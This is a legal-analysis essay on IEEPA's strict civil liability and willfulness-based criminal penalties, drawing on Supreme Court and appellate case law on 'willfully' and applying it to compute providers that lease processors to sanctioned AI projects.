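# Strict civil liability and willful crime under IEEPA as a model for punishing the supply of computing power to barred AI projects

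## How IEEPA punishes violations

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute under which US presidents impose most economic sanctions, has two tiers of punishment. The government may fine a company for breaking a sanctions rule without proving that anyone there meant to break it or even knew who the other party was. This is called strict liability. A court may imprison someone only if that person broke the rule willfully.

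Lawmakers face a similar choice over computing power. A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power, such as a cloud service or a data center operator. Suppose a provider leases several thousand processors to a customer that turns out to be a barred AI project, meaning one that a law, a sanctions listing or an international agreement forbids others to supply. Lawmakers must decide when the provider should pay a fine and when someone who works there should go to prison. IEEPA's two tiers are one possible answer, and courts and regulators have had nearly fifty years to work out what they mean.

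### How a transaction becomes unlawful

IEEPA forbids very little until a president invokes it. The Supreme Court lays out the steps in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from outside the United States, and must declare a national emergency over it. The president may then block or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or a foreign national has an interest. In practice, the president does this by executive order. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs sanctions, writes the detailed regulations and publishes a list of the people and companies the order covers. Americans generally may not do business with anyone on the list unless OFAC grants a license.

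Presidents have used this procedure often. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 emergencies in which presidents had invoked the statute by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The early targets were foreign governments, but later presidents also listed terrorist groups and people who carry out cyberattacks. Listing a foreign AI laboratory, or the shell companies that buy computing power for it, would depart little from this practice. But the statute requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in property, so it would not cover a project with American owners and American money. Congress would need a different law to bar that project, and could copy only the penalties from IEEPA.

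*Learning Resources* did not change those penalties. The Court held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the majority contrasted tariffs with the statute's other powers, which a president might use to sanction foreign actors or control domestic ones engaged in foreign commerce. The ruling therefore concerns what a president may order, and the opinion of the Court does not discuss how the government punishes people who disobey. The ruling could still help a defendant argue that the order behind a charge went beyond the president's powers, though an ordinary ban on dealing with a listed foreign company seems safe from that argument.

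### The penalty section, clause by clause

The penalties are in section 1705 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. Subsection (a) makes it unlawful to violate any license, order, regulation or prohibition under IEEPA, or to attempt, conspire to commit or cause a violation. The ban on causing a violation matters for computing power because many middlemen sell it. If a foreign reseller hides from an American cloud company that its real customer is a listed party, the cloud company breaks the rule by supplying that party, and the reseller is liable for causing the violation.

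Subsection (b) allows a civil penalty against "any person who commits an unlawful act" under subsection (a), up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The clause does not mention knowledge, recklessness, negligence or any other mental state. OFAC imposes the penalty itself. Its Russia regulations, under *Penalties and Findings of Violation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, let it send a pre-penalty notice, negotiate a settlement or issue a penalty notice without first going to a jury. How much of the maximum OFAC seeks depends on its enforcement guidelines, which give good faith a great deal of weight.

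Subsection (c), the criminal tier, covers a person who "willfully commits, willfully attempts to commit, or willfully conspires to commit" an unlawful act, or who aids or abets one. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is the only criminal penalty the section provides for a company. A natural person may also be imprisoned for up to 20 years. The word "willfully" does not appear before "aids or abets", but the omission probably matters less than it seems to, since federal courts ordinarily require an accomplice to intend that the crime succeed. The government can pursue both civil and criminal penalties for the same conduct, since nothing in the section makes the two tiers exclusive.

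Subsection (d), which Congress added in April 2024, gives the government ten years, up from five, to bring either kind of case, counted from the latest date of the violation. For a three-year lease, the ten years would arguably start only when the service stops. According to OFAC's *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024), the longer period covers any violation that was still open to enforcement when the law took effect, meaning those after April 24, 2019. OFAC also announced that it would lengthen its record-keeping rule from five years to ten, so a provider would have to be able to show a decade later whom it served and what it knew.

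The law firm Faegre Drinker's *New and Extended Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations* predicted challenges to OFAC's reading, because courts presume that a new law does not apply retroactively unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The history of the same section gives this argument some support. When Congress (2007) raised the IEEPA penalties, it expressly applied the new civil maximum to pending enforcement actions, and the 2024 clause has no such provision. However, a longer deadline does not make lawful conduct unlawful, and courts have often been more willing to apply one to claims that had not yet expired. This dispute does not affect a compute contract signed today.

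### How the amounts grew

For most of its history, section 1705 was a weak deterrent to a large company. Its past maximums can be reconstructed from the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023). In 1977 the civil maximum was $10,000, and the criminal maximum was a $50,000 fine and ten years in prison. On October 6, 1992, one law raised the civil maximum to $50,000 and another restored it to $10,000. Congress extended the section to attempts in 1996, and in 2006 it raised the civil maximum to $50,000 and the maximum prison term to 20 years.

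Congress greatly increased IEEPA's penalties in October 2007 through the International Emergency Economic Powers Enhancement Act. It multiplied the fixed maximum civil penalty by five and added an alternative maximum of twice the transaction's value, so the penalty for a big contract no longer had a fixed upper limit. It raised the criminal fine from $50,000 to $1 million and added conspiracy, causing a violation, and aiding or abetting to the section. OMB Watch's *Congress Misses Oversight Opportunity on Charities and Anti-Terrorist Financing Laws* connects the increase with the fruit company Chiquita, which had paid a listed terrorist organization in Colombia for protection. The nonprofit accepted the need for higher penalties in cases like that one but complained that Congress had not examined how the sanctions laws affected charities working in dangerous places.

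In a statement in Vote Smart's *International Emergency Economic Powers Enhancement Act*, a supporter said the bill aimed to stop Americans who "deliberately violate" the controls. But its fivefold increase in the civil penalty applies to every violator, including one who made an honest mistake.

The 2007 rewrite also removed a provision under which an officer, director or agent of a corporation who "knowingly" took part in its willful violation could receive the same punishment. To convict a cloud company's sales director today, a prosecutor has to show that the director personally committed the offense, conspired in it or aided it, with the mental state that each of those requires.

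OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised the civil figure from $368,136 to $377,700, effective January 15, 2025. It did not rise in 2026. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the adjustment formula.

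### A 40 million dollar contract

If a provider leases processors to a listed AI developer for $40 million, the maximum civil penalty is $80 million, because twice the transaction is more than $377,700. The government can seek that amount without proving any knowledge. The maximum criminal fine in section 1705 is $1 million, one eightieth as much. A company can therefore face a much larger financial penalty under the civil tier than under the criminal one, at least on the face of the section.

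The fixed maximum of $377,700 per violation applies when a transaction is worth less than $188,850, because twice the transaction's value is then the smaller figure. Below that threshold, the maximum total penalty depends more on the number of violations than on the money that changed hands. *IEEPA Amendment Increases Penalties for Export Control Violations* (2007), an advisory for exporters, notes that the government typically counted export violations by the shipment, but rented computing has no shipments. If OFAC counted every automated session as a violation, 10,000 sessions at five dollars each would bring in $50,000 of revenue and carry a theoretical maximum penalty of about $3.8 billion. A regulator would be unlikely to seek that amount, but the maximum for automated sales depends heavily on how violations are counted.

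The criminal fine can also rise under the general fines statute, section 3571 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which lets a court fine a convicted organization the greatest of three amounts: the figure in the law that defines the offense, $500,000 for a felony, or twice the gross gain or loss from the crime. A lower figure in the law that defines the offense prevails only if that law expressly exempts the offense from section 3571, and section 1705 contains no such exemption. If the $40 million contract cost $28 million to perform and the court took the gain to be the remaining $12 million, the maximum fine would be $24 million. If the court instead counted all the receipts as "gross gain", the maximum would be $80 million, the same as the civil ceiling.

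A court may refuse to use the higher, gain-based fine where calculating the gain would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. A Department of Justice manual for tax prosecutors also warns them to take account of *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, most facts that raise the maximum punishment. In a compute case, prosecutors would therefore have to prove to a jury what the provider earned from the barred customer.

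The criminal tier mainly adds prison, for up to 20 years, and the consequences of a conviction. Prosecutors can seek forfeiture of the proceeds. Section 1705 has no forfeiture clause, but Congress has listed IEEPA offenses among the crimes that support money-laundering charges, and the general forfeiture statutes cover the proceeds of those crimes. The Commerce Department may also bar a person convicted under IEEPA from exporting for up to ten years, which a cloud company that equips data centers abroad might fear more than the fine.

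### The parallel section for AI chips

Compute providers have to follow export controls as well as sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules under that act, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and a 2026 rule extended them to some remote use of the chips. *Congress Significantly Increases Civil and Criminal Penalties for Export and Sanctions Violations* (2007), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that IEEPA also supplied the penalties for EAR violations at the time. When Congress gave export controls their own statute in 2018, it kept the same penalty structure. ECRA's *Penalties* section (50 U.S.C. § 4819) differs from IEEPA's section 1705 mostly in minor ways.

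| | IEEPA, section 1705 | ECRA, section 4819 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil maximum per violation | $377,700 or twice the transaction | $374,474 or twice the transaction |
| Other civil penalties in the section | None | Loss of licenses; ban on exporting |
| Mental state for a criminal conviction | Willfulness | Willfulness |
| Criminal maximum | $1 million; 20 years for individuals | $1 million; 20 years for individuals |
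| Forfeiture clause | None of its own | Proceeds, property used in the violation, exported items |
| Time limit | Ten years | None in the section; the general limit is five years |

The dollar figures come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, as of August 2026. Congress originally set ECRA's figure at $300,000 and IEEPA's at $250,000, but IEEPA's is now slightly higher because it has been adjusted for eleven more years of inflation.

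The forfeiture clause in ECRA is one difference that could matter a good deal to a data center. It covers property that a convicted person used "in any manner" to commit or facilitate the violation, and a prosecutor could try to apply those words to the servers.

Some of the unlawful acts listed in ECRA require a mental state even for a civil fine. Nobody may store, use, finance or service an exported item "with knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. An operator that houses chips it knows were smuggled could break this rule without having exported anything. ECRA also forbids any transaction with intent to evade the controls. The basic prohibition on violating the regulations specifies no mental state and works like IEEPA's civil tier.

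### Five states of mind

Much of the argument over who deserves prison depends on a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. The $40 million lease can illustrate each one.

At the lowest level of culpability, the provider has no guilty state of mind. For example, a customer submits forged papers, and the provider runs sensible checks and has no reason to doubt them. Under strict liability, the provider has still violated the rule and is subject to civil penalties.

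Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose the sales manager sees that the customer is a month-old company with no website, paying through an unrelated firm in another country. The manager would be reckless to sign after realizing that the customer could well be a front for the listed developer.

A manager is willfully blind if they believe it highly probable that a customer is a listed developer and deliberately avoid finding out, for instance by telling the compliance staff to skip the ownership search. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court treated willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge and stressed that recklessness is not enough.

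A manager knows the facts if, for example, the customer tells the manager who it is. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define knowledge more broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that a fact exists. A manager who strongly suspects the truth can therefore have knowledge under the EAR without taking any step to avoid confirming it.

Knowledge of illegality means that the manager knows who the customer is and also knows that supplying it is unlawful. "Willfully" usually refers to this kind of knowledge, although the Supreme Court held in *Bryan v. United States* (1998) that a defendant need not know which particular law the conduct breaks.

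A manager can have one of these two kinds of knowledge without the other. He may know the sanctions rules well but be completely deceived about the customer, or know who the customer is but sincerely believe that the rules do not cover rented computing. On the usual reading, he has not acted willfully in either case, though the company owes a civil penalty in both if the lease was unlawful. The mistake about the law is easy to make in this business because export controls developed around goods that cross a border, and a manager might well think that processors that never leave a building in Virginia are not an export.

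## Bryan v. United States and the meaning of willfulness

IEEPA allows prison sentences only for willful violations, but it does not define "willfully". Courts have taken the meaning largely from *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a Supreme Court case about pistols. The justices had to decide how much a person must know about the law before a jury may find that he broke it willfully.

### Bryan's gun sales

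Sillasse Bryan sold guns in Brooklyn without the federal license that dealers need. He could not have bought the pistols himself, so he used straw purchasers in Ohio, who made false statements when they bought the guns for him. He assured them he would file off the serial numbers, and he resold the guns on street corners known for drug dealing.

Under the gun law Congress passed in 1968, a court could arguably have imprisoned an unlicensed dealer who thought he was acting lawfully. In 1986, partly to protect law-abiding owners, Congress required proof of a mental state for most of the gun offenses. The required mental state was "knowingly" for some offenses and "willfully" for others, including unlicensed dealing.

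The prosecution had no evidence that Bryan had ever heard of the licensing requirement. Bryan asked the trial judge to tell the jurors that they could convict him only if he knew about it. The judge refused and told them that a person acts willfully if he acts "with the bad purpose to disobey or to disregard the law", even if he does not know the specific rule. The jury convicted Bryan of unlicensed dealing and conspiracy, and the Second Circuit affirmed. The Supreme Court took the case to resolve a conflict with the Eleventh Circuit, which had required knowledge of the licensing rule in another case.

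Six of the nine justices upheld the conviction. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for them that the government had to prove that Bryan knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew of the licensing requirement. Stevens reasoned that the jury could infer that Bryan knew he was breaking the law from his use of straw purchasers and his promise to remove the serial numbers.

The Court also upheld the conviction despite a mistake by the trial judge, who had told the jury at one point that the government did not have to prove Bryan knew "he was breaking the law". Stevens noted that the sentence would have been accurate if the judge had added "that required a license". The Court did not reverse because of the error, partly because Bryan had not objected on that ground and the other instructions made it unlikely that the jury was misled. Justice David Souter, who joined the majority, wrote that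 he would have voted to vacate the conviction if Bryan had preserved the objection.

### Three readings of "willfully"

The least demanding reading of the word requires only knowledge of the facts. Courts normally read "knowingly" this way. For example, a person charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun must know that the weapon has the features of a machine gun, but need not know that possessing it is illegal. The Bryan standard also requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. The specific-duty standard requires knowledge of the particular legal duty that the defendant violated. Bryan's case came out differently depending on the reading:

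| Reading of "willfully" | What prosecutors had to prove about Bryan | Evidence at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the facts | He knew that he was regularly reselling guns for profit without a license | The purchases and resales |
| Bryan standard | He also knew that his conduct was unlawful | Straw purchasers, the promise to file off serial numbers, street-corner sales |
| Specific-duty standard | He also knew that the law required a dealer to have a license | None |

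Evidence that a defendant knew the rules is not always hard to find. Stevens described older cases in which gun dealers had lost their licenses for willful violations. In one, inspectors had visited the dealer, pointed out his violations, given him the regulations and explained his obligations, so he could hardly claim that he did not know the rules. A regulator could create similar evidence against a cloud company by writing to it, which would be easier than warning everyone who sells guns on the street, as Bryan did.

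### Why tax and cash cases required more

Bryan's best precedents were two cases in which the Supreme Court had required knowledge of a specific duty. The first involved John Cheek, an American Airlines pilot who stopped filing proper tax returns after 1979 and at one point claimed 60 withholding allowances. He had attended seminars run by a group that considered the tax system unconstitutional, and he testified that he sincerely believed he owed nothing. Courts in civil suits and a lawyer had already told him that his arguments were frivolous. When the jurors reported that they could not agree, the trial judge told them that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defense, and they convicted him about two hours later.

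In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court vacated the conviction and held that willfulness in criminal tax cases means the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". A man who truly believes that wages are not income, however foolish the belief, does not know that he has a duty to report them. The Court justified this special treatment mainly by the complexity of the tax laws. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, objecting that the question of whether wages are income was not complex. He feared that the ruling would encourage taxpayers to cling to frivolous views.

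Jurors can reject the defense by deciding that the defendant is lying, and the more unreasonable the belief, the more likely they are to do so. A second jury convicted Cheek. The Ninth Circuit's *Willfully Defined*, a model jury instruction for tax crimes, also distinguishes a good-faith misunderstanding of the law from disagreement with it, which is no excuse. In *Cheek*, the justices applied the same distinction to claims that the tax laws are unconstitutional. A taxpayer who believes the laws are invalid knows what they require and has decided not to comply, so he takes the risk of being wrong. By the same reasoning, a cloud executive who supplies a listed company because he thinks the president had no power to list it could not use that belief as a defense, though he could still ask the court to strike down the order.

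Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed only with the result in *Cheek*, thought this distinction made no sense, because a person who believes a law is invalid does not believe it imposes a duty on him. He added that taxpayers already had good reason to be careful, because civil penalties applied even to good-faith mistakes. IEEPA's civil penalties give companies the same incentive.

Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 after an evening of blackjack. When he returned with $100,000 in cash, a casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions over $10,000 but not payments by cashier's check. The casino provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks, where he learned that banks had to report large cash transactions too. He then bought cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

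Federal law prohibited "structuring", or splitting up cash transactions to evade the banks' reporting duty, and punished willful violations with up to five years in prison. Ratzlaf admitted that he had tried to avoid the reports but argued that he had not known this was a crime. The Supreme Court accepted that defense by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the structuring offense already required an intent to evade the reports, so "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant knowing that structuring was illegal.

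The government had argued that nobody structures cash innocently. Ginsburg answered with the example of a shop owner who deposits $9,500 in cash twice a week because she thinks that reports of larger deposits would make a tax audit more likely. Other people might avoid the reports because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Blackmun, again in dissent, replied that anyone who deliberately evades a reporting rule knows that the government regulates such transactions and has fair warning. Ten appeals courts had taken his side, and later in 1994 Congress did too, by removing the willfulness requirement from the structuring offense.

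### The "apparently innocent conduct" test

In *Bryan*, Stevens distinguished both cases. The tax and structuring laws were highly technical, he wrote, and could ensnare people engaged in "apparently innocent conduct". Bryan's case posed no such danger because the jury had found that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

This explanation is not entirely satisfying, because Stevens dismissed the danger to innocent people by pointing to what one defendant knew, when that danger depends on what the law prohibits and whom it might catch. If the defendant's knowledge were the whole test, prosecutors could avoid the specific-duty standard in any tax case by showing that the taxpayer knew he was doing something illegal. Stephen Breyer, who joined Stevens's opinion, had given a better explanation as an appeals judge in 1993. He wrote that tax and currency laws sometimes punish conduct that "would not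 strike an ordinary citizen as immoral or likely unlawful". Selling guns with the serial numbers filed off would strike an ordinary citizen that way.

Lower courts have mostly kept the exception narrow. In *United States v. Taylor*, a defendant charged with election fraud argued that she was not familiar with Iowa's election laws and asked for the *Cheek* standard. The Eighth Circuit applied *Bryan* instead. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concludes from the case that the stricter standard remains largely confined to tax crimes and potentially other highly technical regulatory schemes. A compute provider would probably argue that export controls are such a scheme and that renting out processors looks innocent, though appeals courts have generally followed *Bryan* in sanctions cases.

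### Which law must the defendant know he is breaking?

Scalia dissented in *Bryan v. United States*, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and by Ginsburg, who had written the Court's opinion in *Ratzlaf*. He wrote that "the only real question" was "which law?", since everyone agreed that the statute required some knowledge of the law. For the same reason, he argued, the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse did not settle the case.

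Scalia argued that if knowing about any violation is enough, Bryan could be guilty of willfully dealing without a license because he knew that he had not paid New York City's sales tax, or even that the car from which he sold the guns was double-parked or that he had broken Pennsylvania's speed limit on the drive back from Ohio. Scalia would have required a defendant to be generally aware that the act charged, here dealing in guns without a license, was illegal, but not to be able to recite the statute. He considered the statute ambiguous, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve such ambiguity in the defendant's favor.

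Scalia also cited a neighboring section, which prohibits licensed dealers from selling guns to out-of-state buyers unless the sale complies with the laws of both states. Congress told courts to presume that dealers know those laws. Scalia thought Congress would have had little need for this presumption unless a willful violation required knowledge of the law violated. Stevens replied that knowledge of the specific law is enough to prove willfulness but is not necessary.

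Stevens did not answer the double-parking example, but his opinion provides a basis for an answer. He required the defendant to know that "his conduct" was unlawful, and a court can read that phrase to mean the conduct charged. On this reading, other wrongdoing matters only as evidence of that knowledge. Bryan's use of straw purchasers tended to show that he knew his gun business was illegal, while a parking violation would not. The two justices would then disagree only about a person who knows that his gun sales are illegal but does not know that the lack of a license makes them so. The jury could have regarded Bryan as such a person.

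The difference could matter in a compute case. Suppose that a sales manager leases processors to a listed AI developer and hides the revenue to evade taxes, but sincerely believes that sanctions do not cover rented computing. If it is enough that he knows he is committing some crime, his tax fraud makes the sanctions violation willful and exposes him to 20 years in prison. If he must know that the lease itself is unlawful, prosecutors need other evidence, such as proof that he put a false customer name on the contract to get it past the compliance staff. The second interpretation is fairer and fits the facts of *Bryan* just as well, but the Court did not clearly adopt it.

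### Knowing the customer's status

Two later cases raised the mental state that prosecutors must prove under statutes that use the word "knowingly". Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, and his university dismissed him for poor grades. He later fired two guns at a shooting range, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law that prohibits people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the government must prove both that a defendant knew he had a gun and that he knew he belonged to the barred category, according to SCOTUSblog's *Rehaif v. United States*.

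Under *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), courts presume that Congress intends to require a guilty state of mind for each element that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal. Possessing a gun can be innocent, and Rehaif's immigration status made his possession a crime. That status was itself a question of law, but the Court called it a "collateral" one, so a mistake about it is more like a mistake of fact than like ignorance of the gun law.

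Computing power resembles the gun in this respect. Leasing processors is ordinarily lawful but becomes a violation when the customer is on a sanctions list. Even if Congress wrote a compute statute with "knowingly" instead of "willfully", courts would probably require proof that the provider knew both who the customer was and that the customer was barred.

The Supreme Court applied a similar presumption to doctors in *Ruan v. United States* (2022). The law made it a crime to distribute controlled drugs "knowingly or intentionally", except as authorized, and a regulation authorized prescriptions only for a legitimate medical purpose. According to NAAG's *Ruan v. United States, 20-1410* (2022), once a doctor produces evidence that he was authorized, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was acting without authorization or intended to. SCOTUSblog's *Ruan v. United States* reports that all nine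 justices voted to vacate the judgment, though Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately, joined at least in part by two others. A cloud company could be in a comparable position if it held an OFAC license and misjudged which services the license covered.

*Rehaif* and *Ruan* do not change the *Bryan* standard. They bring "knowingly" closer to "willfully", but a "knowingly" requirement still generally does not require proof that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal.

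### Recklessness in civil statutes

"Willfully" can also cover recklessness when it appears in a civil statute. The leading case is *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007). The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires insurers to notify customers in some cases when they charge more because of a credit report, and customers can collect extra damages for willful violations. The Supreme Court held that willful violations include reckless ones. But it found that Safeco had not been reckless, because its reading of an unclear provision was wrong but not objectively unreasonable.

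In *Safeco* the Court asked whether the company's reading of the statute was reasonable, whereas under *Cheek* a taxpayer's sincere belief is an excuse even if it is unreasonable. The *Safeco* Court also said that criminal law usually gives "willfully" a narrower meaning than civil law does.

The older decisions are less consistent. Stevens quoted a 1933 opinion that listed "careless disregard" among the meanings of "willfully", and some courts had revoked gun licenses for indifference to the law's requirements. In a 1993 structuring case, the First Circuit accepted reckless disregard of a legal duty as willful even for a criminal conviction, but the Supreme Court vacated that judgment, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. IEEPA's civil tier has no willfulness requirement, so *Safeco* does not limit it. Legislators who want to punish reckless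 compute providers more heavily than careful ones would do better to write "recklessly" than "willfully", which courts have interpreted inconsistently.

### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

Justice Brett Kavanaugh restated the Bryan standard in March 2025, in his concurrence in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats some kits of gun parts and unfinished frames as firearms. Kavanaugh worried that a business acting in good faith might have trouble telling which products the rule covered, but he thought the willfulness requirement should help protect people who do not know they are breaking the law. He was less sure about protection for background-check violations, where "knowingly" is enough for a conviction, and he suggested that a defendant who did not know the law might argue he had no fair notice.

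Justice Sonia Sotomayor was less sympathetic, writing that a manufacturer in doubt can ask the agency to classify its product and that failing to ask "might suggest willfulness". Her remark is not binding, and a company that never had doubts would have had no reason to ask. Still, BIS and OFAC also answer questions about their rules, so a prosecutor could use the same argument against a provider that failed to ask after its own lawyers had raised concerns.

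The Court spent much of its 2025–26 term on other criminal questions. The Federalist Society's *Criminal Law & Procedure at the Supreme Court* discusses digital privacy, venue, appeal waivers and capital sentencing. Cleary Gottlieb's *United States Supreme Court October 2025 Term in Review* describes two civil rulings that bear more directly on companies that supply a service to wrongdoers. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Court held that an internet provider is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knew of it and did not cut them off. In *Cisco v. Doe*, the Court refused to read aiding-and-abetting liability into two human rights statutes.

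Neither ruling would help a cloud company much under IEEPA, because section 1705 expressly covers aiding and abetting, and a company that supplies a listed developer is itself breaking the sanctions rule.

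## What the appeals courts require in IEEPA prosecutions

*Bryan* concerned a gun law, but the appeals courts have held that its reading of "willfully" also applies to embargoes. They have been less clear about how much of the embargo a defendant must have understood.

### A consultant and the Iran embargo

In 2008 a jury convicted Seyed Mahmood Mousavi of willfully violating the Iran regulations. Mousavi had moved from Iran to the United States in the late 1980s and become a citizen in 1999. In June 2002 he signed a contract with Al Mal, a Kuwaiti company that wanted to invest in Iran. For $50,000, he would help it bid for a mobile phone license with one Iranian partner and set up a bank and a leasing company with another. Al Mal wired him $45,040 between April and June. His tax return for that year reported $11,152 in income, none of it from Al Mal. Tax investigators later found the contract.

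In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), Mousavi argued that the regulations did not clearly cover a promise of future services to a company outside Iran. Judge Sandra Ikuta, writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected this argument because the regulations prohibited any transaction "related to" supplying services to Iran, directly or indirectly, and that included the contract itself. If a rule on computing power had the same wording, a provider could violate it by signing a lease, before supplying any computing power.

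Mousavi also argued that he had not acted willfully, because the government had no evidence that he knew he needed a license from OFAC. He compared the sanctions rules to the technical tax and cash-reporting laws in *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf*. Ikuta thought he was asking for more than those cases required. The government had to prove that the defendant knew of a legal duty, but did not have to prove that he knew which provision created it. She added that Mousavi had a weaker argument than Bryan, whose crime was dealing in firearms without a license, because the Iran regulation banned the transaction itself and a license was only one of several exceptions.

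Ikuta admitted that IEEPA prohibits conduct that is not obviously illegal. But she found the danger to innocent people no greater than in *Bryan*, since prosecutors must prove that defendants knew their actions violated the embargo. This is the most doubtful step in her reasoning, because advising a Kuwaiti investor looks like ordinary business, unlike filing the serial numbers off pistols. How well the knowledge requirement protects innocent people therefore depends on how strictly judges and juries treat the evidence that defendants knew they were violating the embargo.

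The evidence against Mousavi was circumstantial. He had hidden the Al Mal income from the tax authorities, which Ikuta treated as a sign that he knew the work was unlawful. He had also done business in Iran after 1979, obtained Iranian visas for his clients through the Pakistani embassy, and routed trips through other countries because there were no direct flights. Each fact has another possible explanation. A man who hides consulting fees may only want to avoid tax, and a travel organizer may know that the United States restricts trade with Iran without realizing that the restrictions cover advice to a Kuwaiti company. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction because a rational juror could have drawn the government's conclusion from all the facts together. Appeals courts apply only that test when they review the evidence behind a guilty verdict, so their decisions indicate the minimum evidence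 that can support a conviction rather than what it usually takes to persuade a jury.

### Knowledge of the embargo

Ikuta wrote in one passage that defendants must know that their actions violate the US embargo on Iran, and in another that Mousavi had to know that he was "acting unlawfully". The two standards usually lead to the same result, but they differ for a defendant who knows only that he is breaking some other law, the problem Scalia raised in *Bryan*.

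Other circuits have mostly referred to the embargo when describing what a defendant must know. Mazyar Gavidel ran a small trading business in Manhattan and sent $277,045 to Iran, partly through Dubai. The judge told the jurors that they could convict him of violating the embargo only if he knew that sending the money violated it "and was, thus, illegal". The Second Circuit approved this instruction in *United States v. Homa International Trading Corp* (2004). The rules let banks make some transfers to Iran, but the court rejected Gavidel's argument that prosecutors also had to prove he knew he was not a bank entitled to use that exception.

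The Third Circuit used a similar test for the Cuban embargo, which rests on an older statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. In *United States v. Brodie* (2005), Judge Michael Fisher wrote that the government must prove that a defendant had "general knowledge of the law which forbade his actions" and intended to circumvent it, but not that he knew of the specific regulation.

In *United States v. Elashyi* (2008), the Fifth Circuit considered computer exports by five brothers who ran InfoCom, a small company in Texas. They sent some computers to Libya through Malta and Rome, and others directly to Syria. For the Libyan shipments, the court required proof that the brothers knew they were prohibited from exporting goods to Libya. For the Syrian shipments, it required proof that they knew they could not export computers without a license, because the law banned only unlicensed exports to Syria.

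These decisions come close to the position Scalia took in his *Bryan* dissent. The law firm Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Affirms Constitutionality of Arms Export Control Act* reads *Homa* as requiring a defendant to know that he is violating the Iran embargo, but not which part of it. None of these courts said it was departing from *Bryan*, and none adopted the *Cheek* standard. Only *Elashyi*'s wording seems to require more, because it made knowledge of the licensing requirement an element of the Syrian charges. But Haynes did not demand much evidence of that knowledge. She reasoned that the brothers had exported computers to the Middle East for years and had targeted Syria as a market, and that the legal question "was not a close one", since all but the most antiquated computers needed a license.

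That inference would be weaker for many AI chips. Export rules cover them based on technical measures such as processing performance, so a salesperson might honestly not know which side of a threshold a product falls on.

### Mistakes about what the rules cover

A defendant may know that an embargo exists and still believe that it does not cover his own transactions. Stefan Brodie, the president of a Pennsylvania company that sold water-purification resins, made this argument. He and his brother also controlled a British company that made the resins, and both companies took part in sales to Cuba. Brodie said he did not know the American company was involved and believed the British company could lawfully sell to Cuba on its own.

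Brodie was wrong about the law, because the Cuban regulations covered foreign companies that Americans own or control. Fisher did not decide whether the mistake would excuse him. A jury could find that Brodie knew the American company was involved, or was willfully blind to it, and he admitted knowing that the American company could not trade with Cuba. The Third Circuit therefore reinstated the guilty verdict that the trial judge had set aside, but it left open the possibility of a new trial over prosecutors' inflammatory remarks. Under the *Bryan* standard, a sincere belief that the British sales were lawful should be a defense to a charge based on those sales alone. A cloud company that serves a barred customer from a foreign subsidiary could easily make the same mistake.

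Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, sold Iran's state petrochemical company ChemPlan, a program that helped chemical companies compare processes and costs. He relied on IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials", such as books and films, which the president may not restrict. OFAC accepts that software can qualify, but its regulations exclude materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), Judge Anthony Scirica upheld that limit and found enough evidence that Amirnazmi tailored the program to each buyer. The trial court had instructed the jury that the government must disprove the exemption beyond a reasonable doubt.

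Scirica deferred to OFAC's reading under *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A court taking up the question for the first time today would have to interpret the exemption itself. A company that sells the same program to everyone has a better claim to the exemption than one that rents out processors, because renting out processors is a service.

Amirnazmi also argued that the regulations were too vague. Scirica answered that a business in doubt can ask OFAC, and that the willfulness requirement protects people who fail to understand the rules. He quoted the trial judge's remark that "this is a case where ignorance of the law is a defense". Amirnazmi had called OFAC's hotline, but only the day after customs officers questioned him a second time. On the call, he did not explain how ChemPlan worked or mention his earlier sales.

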